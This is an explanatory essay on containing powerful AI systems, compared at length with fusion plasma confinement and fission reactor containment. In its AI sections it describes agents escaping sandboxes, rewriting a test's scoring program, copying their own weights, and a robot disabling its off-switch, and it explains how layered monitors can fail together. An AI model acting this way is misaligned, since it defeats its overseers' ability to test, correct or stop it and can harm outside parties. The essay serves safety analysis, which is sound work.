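# Containment as a research problem for powerful AI, compared with nuclear fusion and other hazardous technologies

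## What containing an AI system means, and where the fusion comparison comes from

Containment, in artificial intelligence (AI), means keeping an AI system and the effects of its actions within boundaries that do not depend on the system's cooperation. It is part of AI safety and takes most of its tools from computer security, where engineers have long had to run programs they do not trust. Fields outside computing faced similar problems earlier. Fusion researchers have to confine a hot plasma, operators of fission reactors have to keep radioactive material inside a building, and microbiologists have to keep dangerous organisms inside a laboratory.

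The comparison with fusion goes back at least to November 2014, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, used it in a short online comment. Russell probably did not mean that a powerful AI needs a strong vessel around it, as a plasma does, although that is the natural way to read the comparison.

### Models, agents and the computers they run on

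In current AI, a model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. One common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 interview in Quanta Magazine, Russell gave the example of DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the image on the screen and the goal of raising the score. Nobody told it what an alien or a bullet was, or what counts as fair play. If there is a way to raise the score that the designers did not foresee, training will favour it like any other.

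A model that only answers questions affects the world only when a person acts on its answers. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a text window for typing commands to a computer). Developers run evaluations, or tests of what a system can do or tends to do, on both kinds of model, often before release and with some safeguards turned off.

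An agent under test usually runs in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which the operating system lets a program use only certain files and resources. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer inside the real one, so the program inside never accesses the real hardware directly. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world.

None of these methods is perfect. Sandboxes and virtual machines are software, and software has vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in the code that let someone do what the programmers meant to forbid. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reported a search of a public register of vulnerabilities and concluded that sandboxes were not yet fully secure. It also cited then-recent flaws in leading virtual-machine products. An air gap is simpler, but it can make developers'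 work harder, and Babcock and his colleagues expected some developers to create unplanned connections to get round a technical problem.

### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system with roughly human ability or more across a wide range of tasks. They define containment as preventing the system from "tampering with its environment without authorization" and "maintaining the integrity of observations" that people make of it during testing. This definition works just as well for today's agents.

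In one kind of security test, staff hide a password on a practice server with a known weakness and instruct an agent to break in and retrieve it. The agent works from a command line, a log records every command, and a scoring program compares its answer with the correct one. If the agent gets onto the internet and breaks into a real company's server, containment has clearly failed. By the definition, containment also fails if the agent stays inside the container but rewrites the scoring program to award full marks, because the developer then has a false result and may rely on it when deciding how to release the model. An air gap would not prevent this second failure. Babcock and colleagues likewise point out that cutting the network reduces the number of ways out but does not protect the test data.

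An agent need not be malicious to do either thing. The 2016 paper has a thought experiment about a very capable system whose only objective is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number its field can hold, 2³¹ − 1. A system that optimises the score would treat such a bug as one more available action, like jumping. If the software around the game happens to pass the score along in a wider format, a still larger number becomes possible, and further vulnerabilities might let the system out of the simulated console and onto the server running it. By then it would have broken out of two restricted environments, raising its score enormously each time. The paper allows that what happens next may be harmless, and it describes systems clever enough to worry about as still some way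 off.

Developers learn how capable a system is and what it is inclined to do mainly by evaluating it, so they have to build the container before they know how strong it needs to be. Babcock and colleagues therefore ask for one that would hold even for a system much more intelligent than its testers expected. Engineers in most fields do not face such a severe demand, because they can usually put an upper limit on the load.

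### Alignment, monitoring, theft and spread

People use "containment" loosely, and four neighbouring ideas get mixed up with it.

Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. An aligned agent in the security test would leave the real company alone even with unrestricted network access. If developers could be sure of that, they would need much less containment, but the test is partly meant to find out. An aligned agent can also be wrong about the facts. If a technician misconfigures the network so that the practice server's address leads to a real server, a well-intentioned agent will attack the real one, because it has every reason to think that server is the target. A container that blocks the route protects the company whether the agent is misaligned or mistaken. But it cannot improve the agent's aims, and most of the container is gone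 once the developer gives the same agent to customers, with live accounts and a browser.

Russell's off-switch example, from the lecture slides *AI*, illustrates the difference between alignment and containment. A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has an incentive to disable its off-switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Russell's remedy is to leave the robot uncertain about what people really want. A person will presumably press the switch only when that leads to a better outcome by human standards, so a robot that pursues human values, and knows it may have them wrong, has a reason to allow it. This approach is alignment because it relies on the robot's willingness to be switched off, whereas containment requires a switch that works even when the robot has every reason to stop it.

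Monitoring means having people or another program watch what the system does. In the test, staff would see the agent start to probe an address outside the practice network and could end the run. Monitoring would not close the route, though, and if the alarm came a few minutes late, the company would already have an intruder. The boundary between monitoring and containment is blurred in practice, because Babcock and colleagues want a container to include tripwires, automatic checks that can halt the run when something looks wrong. Monitoring also needs the second half of the definition to work, because a log that the agent can edit is not much use as evidence.

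Protecting model weights means keeping out thieves, who could copy the file, run the model on their own computers and ignore the developer's rules. Some of the same defenses also help contain an agent, but a thief starts outside with no permissions, while the agent starts inside with a command line and permission to run code. A company could therefore have flawless protection against thieves and still have its agent break into someone else's server during an evaluation. The two problems merge if an agent copies itself to another computer, because it would then have escaped and taken the weights with it. Babcock and colleagues expect such copying to be among the subgoals of a wide range of test systems.

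The last of the four senses is limiting the spread of a technology through society. Fortune (2026) sorts the most vocal commentators on AI into those who praise it and those who urge restraint, "or even containment", and places Russell among the latter. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also uses the word in this wide sense. The boundary here is around a whole technology and consists of laws, licences and treaties. Such measures might determine whether the developer may build the agent, or who may buy it, but they don't contain the agent during the test. Even a perfect test container would not affect a competitor who trains a similar model the following year.

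### What Russell compared with fusion

Russell's comparison came out of an argument about where the danger from AI lies. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of his own industry, asked readers to imagine cheap printed drones that kill people. The drones might be launched by disaffected teenagers, terrorists or an AI program. Lanier thought it made no real difference which. In his view, the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to deal with that whatever controls it.

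Russell (2014) replied on the same website in *Of myths and moonshine*, arguing that the danger lies in the system's objective. A system that is very good at making decisions is one that scores well on a utility function, a numerical statement of the goal that a human designer wrote. Russell argued that this function may not match human values, which are hard to define, and that a capable system will tend to preserve itself and gather resources because both help with almost any task.

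He added that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* free variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible even though the system did exactly what its designers asked.

The fusion comparison comes at the end, in a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reproduced on its website. Russell writes that researchers would have to solve the value alignment problem even for fairly unintelligent machines. He sees cause for optimism if people understand that value alignment is part of AI itself, "much as containment is an intrinsic part of modern nuclear fusion research". He mentions that the internet would let a machine's decisions do irreversible damage, but his remedy is to change the goals of the field,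 not to disconnect machines from it. Of the two men, Lanier is the one concerned with what a system can reach, which is what a container limits, though he has laws and institutions in mind rather than sealed computers.

The later versions support this. Russell's lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, present "boxing" on its own slide as one of several research proposals. They cover restrictions on research separately, under the 1975 Asilomar workshop, where biologists agreed to limits on their own DNA experiments. The fusion comparison appears elsewhere, where Russell responds to critics who call worried researchers Luddites, or enemies of new machines. He says the goal is to let AI research continue with good outcomes, and that solving that problem should be part of the field "just as containment is a part of fusion research". Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell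 on the long-term future of AI*, a notice of a public lecture Russell gave under that title in Cambridge, likewise lists containment and value alignment as two research problems.

Russell used the fusion comparison for years. Sophos News' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons* reports a 2015 interview with the journal *Science* in which he urged that students learn to regard human values as fusion researchers regard containment. In slides from January 2017, he asks whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment (Russell, 2017). His 2015 essay for Edge, however, argues for value alignment at some length without mentioning fusion. In October 2019, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, makes the same retort about nuclear engineers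 who point out the need to control a fission reaction. Fusion and fission pose very different control problems, so his switch from one to the other suggests that his argument never depended on the physics.

### Two readings of the comparison

On Russell's own reading, the comparison is about how a discipline defines itself. Fusion researchers treat containment as part of their ordinary work, not as a matter of ethics or a job for a separate committee, and he wanted AI researchers to treat safety the same way.

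The comparison expresses a hope for AI better than it describes how AI works. A fusion reaction stops when confinement fails, so a researcher who neglects the problem has no working reactor, but a model with badly chosen aims may still run well and sell. Russell's answer was that the market would punish bad values. In the Quanta Magazine interview, he imagines a domestic robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the cat for the children's dinner. He thought people would stop buying the robots after one or two such cases. This seems right for failures that customers can see, but it is much less convincing for rare failures or for harm to strangers, such as the company in the security test, which had never bought anything from the developer.

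The other reading is that a powerful AI literally needs a container, as a plasma does. Russell can't be cited in support of it. His slide on boxing describes sealing the system off from its environment, then adds "But not completely!" The difficulty is that a system must be able to send something out to be of any use, and that gives it a channel to the world. He was no more hopeful about switching off a superintelligent machine, since it would have anticipated that.

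Still, Russell had not dismissed boundaries altogether. He told Quanta it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of raising the score. The program also could not tamper with the mechanism that displays the score, because it could act only within the game and had no robot arm. That second point would be much harder to prove for a system that can act in the real world. Limiting what a system can touch may therefore make it easier to establish what the system will do, so work on containers could help with the alignment problem that Russell was actually writing about. The literal reading, though, needs its own evidence from containers that people have built and the ways they have failed.

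## Nuclear fusion: a reaction that stops when confinement fails

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fusion reaction to produce combines two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide fast enough to come within range of the short-range force that holds nuclei together. Particles move faster in a hotter gas, so a reactor must heat its fuel to over 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature, the electrons have separated from their atoms and the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles.

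Chip.pl's *Przełom w fuzji jądrowej* (2026) notes that no known material survives direct contact with anything as hot as a fusion plasma. Contact would also ruin the plasma. It is so thin that a cold wall quickly drains its heat, and atoms knocked off the wall mix into it and radiate more heat away. The container therefore has to keep the plasma away from its walls.

### Magnetic and inertial confinement

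The best-developed magnetic container is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vacuum chamber surrounded by magnets. Operators let a little gas into the chamber and drive an electric current through it, which turns it into plasma. The plasma's charged particles spiral along the magnetic field lines and cannot easily cross them. They would run out of the ends of a straight tube, so the magnets bend the field into a ring. A simple ring-shaped field still lets particles escape, because it is stronger on the inside of the bend, which makes them drift sideways. The current in the plasma twists the field lines, which corrects most of this drift.

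Radio waves and beams of fast atoms then heat the plasma further. Once fusion begins, the charged helium nuclei stay in the magnetic field and heat the plasma. The neutrons have no charge, so they fly straight to the wall with four-fifths of the energy, which a power plant would collect there as heat.

Inertial confinement relies on the fuel burning before it has time to fly apart, rather than on a magnetic field. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams enter a small metal can and heat its inner surface, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a tiny fuel capsule, driving the rest inward to crush the deuterium and tritium at the centre. A hot spot ignites there, the burn spreads into the denser fuel around it, and everything blows apart. Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* reports that in a 2021 shot,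 a plasma about as wide as a human hair released its energy in about 100 trillionths of a second.

### How long a plasma has to keep its heat

In 1955 J. D. Lawson worked out what a useful fusion system would require. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) goes through the derivation. The central quantity is the energy confinement time, τ, which is the time the plasma takes to lose as much heat as it contains. To stay hot with no outside heating, the plasma must gain at least as much heat from the helium nuclei its fusion reactions produce as it loses.

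Suppose each cubic metre contains *n* nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The helium then supplies a heating power of n²⟨σv⟩ε/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at temperature *T*, and ε is the energy of one helium nucleus, 3.5 million electronvolts. The heat content is 3nT, so the loss rate is 3nT/τ. If the gain has to cover the loss, then

nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩ε)

Multiplying both sides by *T* gives the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Physicists state the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, ⟨σv⟩ rises about as fast as T², so the required triple product barely changes and a single threshold is a fair guide. Wurzel and Hsu also account for heat the plasma radiates away, and calculate a minimum triple product of 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at 14 keV.

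Take a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV, or about 170 million degrees. With the threshold rounded to 3 × 10²¹, the energy confinement time has to be

τ = 3 × 10²¹ / (10²⁰ × 15) = 2 seconds

That plasma is about 250,000 times thinner than air. An inertial machine confines its fuel for only a ten-billionth of a second, so the fuel has to be tens of billions of times denser than the plasma in the example.

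Density and confinement time can substitute for each other. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should reach an energy confinement time of 3.7 seconds at 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, according to the projections in Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criteria*. SPARC, a planned American tokamak, would operate with 0.77 seconds at four times that density. Temperature can't be traded as freely, because too few nuclei fuse outside a limited range. The American tokamak TFTR holds the tokamak record for the triple product, largely because of ion temperatures above 40 keV, but it never produced more than about a quarter of the power used to heat it.

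### Records for time and energy

Most of the records in the news are for how long a plasma lasted, which is different from τ. On 12 February 2025 the French tokamak WEST sustained a hydrogen plasma for 1,337 seconds, about 22 minutes, according to CEA-IRFM's *WEST sets a new plasma duration record* (2025). Over that time 2.6 billion joules passed through the plasma, an average of about 2 megawatts. In February 2026 the Shanghai company Energy Singularity claimed the same duration for its machine, according to ARY News' *Shanghai startup’s ‘Artificial Sun’ achieves major fusion milestone* (2026).

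EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, China, set its record of 1,066 seconds in high-confinement mode on 20 January 2025, at nearly 70 million degrees, as ITER's *Fusion world* reports. In this mode, the plasma's edge insulates better. The run was still the last milestone on EAST's list in September 2026, according to *EAST建成运行20周年 等离子体运行次数超过16万次* (帅 and 褚, 2026), a report on the machine's twentieth anniversary. Hotter plasmas are harder to sustain. KSTAR in South Korea kept one at 100 million degrees for 48 seconds in its 2023–24 campaign, according to OKDiario's *South Korea kept an artificial sun alive for 102 seconds*.

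A plasma that loses heat quickly can stay hot if it is continuously heated, just as a badly insulated house stays warm all winter with the heating on. The longest energy confinement time measured for a tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables is about 0.8 seconds, from the Joint European Torus (JET) in England in November 1991. The EAST shots they list, from 2012 to 2018, are all below 0.06 seconds. If the 2025 plasma was similar, it lost and regained its entire heat content well over ten thousand times.

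Energy gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the plasma or target. NIF first exceeded a gain of 1 on 5 December 2022, when it reached 1.5. On 7 April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs it. That was still the record when a Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), appeared in November 2026. According to the same report, the laser system draws far more energy than reaches the target, so the facility as a whole uses much more energy than it produces.

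No magnetic fusion machine has broken even yet. The highest gain in a tokamak is 0.64, which JET reached in 1997. In 2023, JET produced more energy in a single shot, 69 megajoules, but at a gain of 0.37.

### Instabilities and disruptions

EUROfusion's *World record fusion plasma in Europe* calls plasma "naturally unstable". Plasma pushes outward against the magnetic field, and under some conditions a small bulge or kink grows instead of dying away. Physicists cannot yet predict all of this behaviour from theory. Google DeepMind (2026), which is developing AI tools for fusion, describes much of the underlying physics as poorly understood.

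In a common instability of high-confinement plasmas, pressure builds up at the edge and escapes in sudden bursts. Each burst can expel up to a tenth of the stored energy, according to OKDiario's *Récord en la fusión británica*. The bursts can permanently damage the wall. For years, according to Chip.pl, operators had to choose between high performance with that risk and safer operation at lower output. The EAST team has since held a plasma without the bursts for about a minute by adding small amounts of impurity gas. The gas cools the exhaust, while fine turbulence continuously lets heat out through the edge. In Britain, the MAST Upgrade tokamak reached four different burst-free or nearly burst-free states in its 2025–26 campaign.

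In a disruption, the plasma loses most of its heat within thousandths of a second, and the current running through it collapses soon afterwards. The heat can melt parts of the wall, and the sudden change in current puts large forces on the chamber. One cause is a plasma that is too dense. Révolution Énergétique's *Les records s'enchaînent dans la fusion nucléaire* describes the Greenwald limit, a density above which physicists expected instabilities to disrupt the plasma. EAST exceeded it in early 2026 by controlling the plasma carefully from the moment it formed.

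Inertial fusion has its own instabilities. Small uneven patches in the capsule grow as it implodes and mix shell material into the fuel. Livermore researchers reduced the problem by replacing a thin, sharp-edged layer of tungsten in the shell with tungsten whose concentration rises and falls gradually. According to the November 2026 report, the new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design.

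### When confinement fails

When confinement fails, the plasma cools and fusion stops. There is no chain reaction to run away, as the International Atomic Energy Agency points out, according to OKDiario. Fusion needs hot fuel, and once the fuel cools, the reactions stop producing heat. Below 4.3 keV, about 50 million degrees, a deuterium–tritium plasma can't reheat itself because it radiates more power than its helium nuclei put back, at any density and even with otherwise perfect confinement (Wurzel and Hsu also derive this).

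The chamber also contains very little fuel. A cubic metre of the plasma in the worked example contains less than half a milligram, and the plasma's heat would bring about two litres of water to the boil. A large tokamak holds hundreds of cubic metres of plasma, enough to wreck expensive components, but the damage from the plasma itself stays inside the machine. In inertial fusion, every shot, including the record ones, ends when confinement is lost.

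Tritium is a separate problem because the magnetic field that confines the plasma does not keep tritium in the building. It is radioactive, with a half-life of about twelve years, and because it is a form of hydrogen, it can seep through hot metal and become part of water. Most of a power plant's tritium would be in pipes, storage tanks and walls, and would remain there after the plasma had gone out. Containing it requires sealed vessels, filters and monitoring, much like those a fission plant needs for its radioactive material. In a briefing on magnetic fusion, Princeton University (2016) expects fusion power to face the same four public worries as fission: weapons proliferation, waste, accidents and attack.

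So a fusion plant has two containers. The first makes the reaction possible, a job physicists call confinement. The second protects people nearby from leaks, and the reaction would run without it.

### Does AI reward containment in the same way?

Russell was right that fusion researchers treat containment as part of their ordinary work. Wurzel and Hsu say that making, heating and controlling stable plasmas has driven the whole discipline of plasma physics since the 1950s. The work requires large hardware. A single magnet that a Hefei institute finished testing in June 2026 weighs 582 tonnes, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' achieves full localization of core technologies* (2026). Investors also pay for this work. Banks (2026), in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, reports that some 70% of fusion firms expect private fusion to supply commercial electricity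 by the 2030s, which it can't do without confinement.

Fusion researchers work on confinement because it produces fusion. With a longer energy confinement time, a lower density is enough for fusion, and a smoother capsule produces more neutrons. In AI terms this is capability research, and it isn't safety research by default, since a better-confined plasma is more powerful. On 1 October 2025 Livermore used a NIF shot to expose weapons-grade plutonium to intense neutron radiation, to test how warheads would survive a nuclear encounter.

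An AI model has the abilities its training gave it, whether or not it runs in a sandbox. A stronger sandbox won't make it better at mathematics or programming, and cutting off its internet access may make it less useful. An agent that escapes keeps working, quite possibly with access to more computers and data than before. A developer can therefore neglect containment and still have an impressive system, whereas a fusion laboratory can't sustain a reaction without confinement.

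Fusion and AI also differ in who bears the damage from a failure. Fusion has had a real trade-off between performance and safety, because running at high output risked edge bursts that damage the reactor wall. The operator owns the wall, so it would pay for the damage and is also able to prevent it. OKDiario reports that, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which runs MAST Upgrade, the wear would require such frequent repairs without a remedy that fusion could not compete on price. When an AI agent breaks into another company's server during a test, much of the damage falls on that company, which had no say in how the developer built the sandbox.

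Fusion researchers can also improve a container by trial and error, even with an incomplete theory. They can run many experiments, and a lost plasma is usually obvious at once and has minor consequences. The EAST tokamak has produced more than 160,000 plasmas in twenty years. An AI agent's escape, by contrast, may go unnoticed for some time and may harm people outside the experiment.

Containment of an AI system looks more like containment of tritium than confinement of plasma. It limits harm to others, the system can keep running after containment fails, and the owner has weaker reasons to perfect it than a fusion operator has to perfect plasma confinement.

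One could reply, following Russell's argument that the market would punish bad values, that an agent that exceeds its limits is hard to sell. A company that gives an agent access to its email and accounts wants it to leave other files alone, and will stop paying if the agent deletes a database or sends money to the wrong person. Staying within bounds is part of what makes such a product work, just as holding heat is part of what makes a reactor work. Safety and commercial success overlap here, and the overlap should grow as customers give agents more important tasks.

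This restores only part of the comparison. An agent that oversteps its limits once in ten thousand tasks may still sell well, and its developer can decide that the remaining failures cost less than fixing them. Customers will also pay more for an agent with a browser and a payment card, which gives developers some commercial reason to expand what agents can access. Customers also have little influence over testing before release.

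The reply works better for alignment, which is Russell's subject, than for containers, because customers want an agent that behaves well after it leaves the test container. His comparison is therefore still somewhat persuasive about where the field might find its motivation, but it gives much less reason to expect that developers will build strong test containers simply because they want to sell good agents.

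## Nuclear fission: distance, containment buildings and layers that fail together

A fission reactor gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, usually of uranium-235. Each split also releases two or three neutrons, and the chain reaction runs steadily when, on average, one of them splits another nucleus. The fuel is solid and stays in place, so the reaction doesn't depend on a container the way fusion does. The container is there to hold in the fragments of the split nuclei, called fission products, which are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat after the operators stop the chain reaction. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, enough for about 1,000 MW of electricity, still produces about 200 MW just after shutdown and roughly 15 MW a day later. Without cooling, this heat melts the fuel.

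A fission reactor's containment building, like the tritium barriers in a fusion plant, is meant to protect people outside. Engineers and regulators have argued since the 1940s about how to build such containers and how much to trust them.

### Seventeen miles of empty land

The first container was distance. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the government's reactors and later licensed private ones, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. According to Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, an official history of early nuclear regulation, the committee started from the worst accident it could postulate in a reactor with no containment building. Half the fission products escape in a cloud, which spreads with the weather while people try to leave. At the edge of the empty zone a person would still receive 300 roentgens, a dose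 that makes anyone gravely ill and kills some. The result was a rule of thumb:

R = 0.01 √P

Here R is the radius of the exclusion area in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. A 10 MW reactor needs a radius of one mile, and a 3,000 MW reactor needs 17.3 miles. Because the radius grows with the square root of the power, the exclusion area grows in proportion to the power, as the stock of fission products does. At 3,000 MW the area is about 940 square miles, three times the land area of New York City. Writers often date the rule to a committee report of 1950, but Mazuzan and Walker say it existed by 1948.

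### How buildings replaced distance

A power industry could not run on those terms, because transmission lines are expensive and utilities wanted their plants close to the cities they served. General Electric's designers had already found an alternative at West Milton, New York, where they enclosed a submarine reactor in a large steel shell because Schenectady, Troy and Albany were only 25 to 30 miles away. The Argonne laboratory near Chicago soon put a reactor inside a gastight concrete building, and the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which started up in December 1957, also had a containment structure. Nearly every American power reactor after that had one, and the Indian Point plant, 24 miles from New York City, had one inside another.

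A draft Atomic Energy Commission table shows how much a containment building could reduce the empty land required around a reactor. For a 1,500 MW reactor, the old rule gives an exclusion radius of about 12 miles, or about 470 square miles of empty land. With containment, the table reduces the radius to 0.7 miles, or about 1.5 square miles. It still restricts much of the land farther out. Between 0.7 and 13.3 miles, people may live only where they can evacuate in time, and the nearest city must be at least 17.7 miles away.

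The saving came from assuming a different accident. AEC staff and the safeguards committee settled on a "maximum credible accident", in which a large coolant pipe breaks, the water flashes to steam and the fuel melts. About 16% of the fission products, including all of the noble gases and half of the iodine, reach the air inside the building. The building leaks 0.1% of its contents a day, so only about one part in 12,000 of the airborne material escapes in the first two hours. The old rule assumed that half of all the fission products escaped in a cloud.

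Almost everything now depended on the containment building. In the maximum credible accident, the two inner barriers both fail: the metal cladding around the fuel, and the steel vessel and pipes that hold the coolant. Regulators assumed that the third barrier, the building, would hold. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards knew this was a weak point, and called the assumption tacit in *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter to the AEC's chairman. Its members were "more confident, but not certain" that failing steel would tear rather than shatter into fragments that could pierce the building's wall. They also wanted cities to be far enough away to limit the radiation dose even if the building failed completely.

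They also opposed putting numbers into regulations. They wrote that no experiment could yet confirm the figures, and that official numbers would give a false sense of certainty and make plant owners less alert. Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's staff work on hazards, thought instead that companies would do more research to "beat the system" by showing that their own reactors were safer than the standard figures. Beck got much of what he wanted in the siting criteria of 1962. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission summarises them, the criteria capped the dose over two hours at the edge of the exclusion area at 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. (For gamma rays, a rem equals a roentgen.) Mazuzan and Walker call the thyroid figure completely arbitrary.

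### Who had to prove what

Teller's committee asked reactor designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to build safety equipment that would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible accident that the designer had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. Industry normally learned by trial and error, but Teller wrote that for reactors "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic". The committee's first engineer thought safeguards should come from experience instead. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

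By 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report for each planned reactor. The contractor had to list the known dangers, give the experiments and calculations behind its estimates, and say how much radioactive material a failure might release and who lived nearby. Silverman (1960), the committee's later chairman, wrote in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* that "the applicant must show" that the reactor meets the general criteria at its chosen site. He asked for at least three independent physical barriers, unless it could be shown that the reactor could not break through fewer. The criteria applied only to designs with an operating record. A novel reactor was to be built at an isolated site, and the less anyone knew about how it would behave, the more isolated the site had to be.

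In practice the regulator was less strict than this suggests. The AEC had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and in 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Three years later the committee reviewed a plant at Elk River, Minnesota. The company's own accident analysis estimated that a person at the edge of the exclusion area would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid over eight hours, sixteen times the later limit. The committee and staff both thought this much too high as a standard, but they recommended the site, with conditions on how much the building could leak and on buying more land.

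### Three accidents

Three major reactor accidents have since tested these barriers. The table gives the release from each of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid. Releases are in terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second).

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and cladding | About half the core melted | Destroyed | Melted in three reactors |
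| Vessel and pipes | Coolant escaped through a valve; the vessel held | Burst | Melted fuel broke through |
| Containment | Held | No full containment | Leaked at all three |
| Iodine-131 released | About 0.6 | About 1,760,000 | 100,000 to 500,000 |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and drained coolant from the reactor. Because of a misleading indicator light, the operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Two barriers failed, much as in the maximum credible accident, but the cause was a small leak and a human error rather than a large broken pipe. Hydrogen burned inside the containment building later that day, and the building withstood it. The plant still released a large quantity of radioactive noble gases, partly because pumps had carried contaminated water to a neighbouring building without such containment. But noble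 gases disperse without lodging in the body, and the average dose to people nearby was less than that from a chest X-ray or two.

Operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test at low power with several safety systems switched off. In this reactor design, steam bubbles in the coolant increase the power. The control rods had graphite tips, which also increased the power briefly as the rods went in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged, and within seconds an explosion blew off the reactor's lid and the roof above it. Fire and heat carried fission products into the air for about ten days. *Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (Bodanski, 2004) lists 31 deaths and about 30,000 possible deaths from cancer. The second figure is based on the assumption, which scientists still dispute, that the risk stays proportional to the dose even at the lowest doses.

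Chernobyl released about three million times as much iodine as Three Mile Island. This ratio overstates the effect of a containment building, because much of the iodine at Three Mile Island dissolved in water, and a western containment building might not have survived the Chernobyl explosion. Still, Three Mile Island is the best evidence that the containment building, the third barrier, can hold after the first two have failed.

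Bodanski wrote in 2004 that Chernobyl and the two other fatal reactor accidents he discussed had limited relevance to commercial light-water reactors, the kind most countries use. The reactors at Fukushima were light-water reactors with containment. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The reactors shut down as designed, and diesel generators took over the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of about 14 metres hit the site, which was designed for less than 6 metres. It flooded generators, switchgear and batteries at the same time. Without cooling, three cores melted, and the heat and pressure made the containment vessels leak. Hydrogen escaped and exploded, blowing apart the outer buildings.

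The American siting rule, as published by FindLaw, already covers sites with several reactors. It treats reactors as independent if an accident in one would not start an accident in another. At Fukushima, one explosion did spread this way, when hydrogen from the third reactor passed through shared pipes into the building of the fourth. But the sea did far more damage, and that damage didn't have to spread from reactor to reactor. Two reactors at the same plant escaped meltdown largely because one of their generators used air for cooling instead of seawater and stood on higher ground.

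### When one cause defeats every barrier

Defence in depth means using several protective layers, so that one failure does not cause harm. The case for it is a multiplication. Suppose that each of three barriers fails once in every 100 occasions on which the plant needs it, and that the failures have nothing to do with each other. All three then fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

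or once in a million occasions. No single barrier could plausibly be that good, and no engineer could test one long enough to find out.

Suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that hits all three at once, such as a flood. Such an event has probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 occasions. The remaining independent failures add less than one in a million to this. Safety engineers call the 5% a beta factor and this kind of event a common-cause failure. The percentages are illustrative, but they show how even a small shared cause can make the system about 500 times more likely to fail than if the barriers failed independently.

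A fourth barrier wouldn't help if the same flood reaches it. Making every barrier ten times as reliable would bring the figure to one in 20,000 if the shared fraction stays the same. Getting back to one in a million by removing shared causes alone would mean cutting the shared fraction from one failure in 20 to about one in 10,000. The air-cooled generator at Fukushima did something like this for two reactors, because it didn't share the weakness that made the others fail.

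Barriers can also depend on each other because one failure puts a greater load on the next. In the mid-1960s American experts realised that in the much larger reactors then on order, a molten core might break through the containment building. The building was no longer an independent barrier, and the AEC began to rely more on emergency cooling systems to keep the core from melting. Engineers later adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which traces chains of failures like these and estimates how likely each one is. *Book Review*, an essay on *Safe Enough?*, a history of the method, describes its introduction as arduous and often controversial.

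### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Of these safeguards, layering applies most directly to AI. An agent under test might run in a sandbox on a virtual machine, behind a filter that blocks most network traffic, while another model monitors its actions. OpenAI, for example, now relies on layered safeguards. As in a fission plant, layers that share a weakness can fail together. If one administrator password opens all of them, or one mistaken configuration file controls both the filter and the alarm, three layers may protect little better than one. A monitor trained on much the same data as the agent may also miss the same things.

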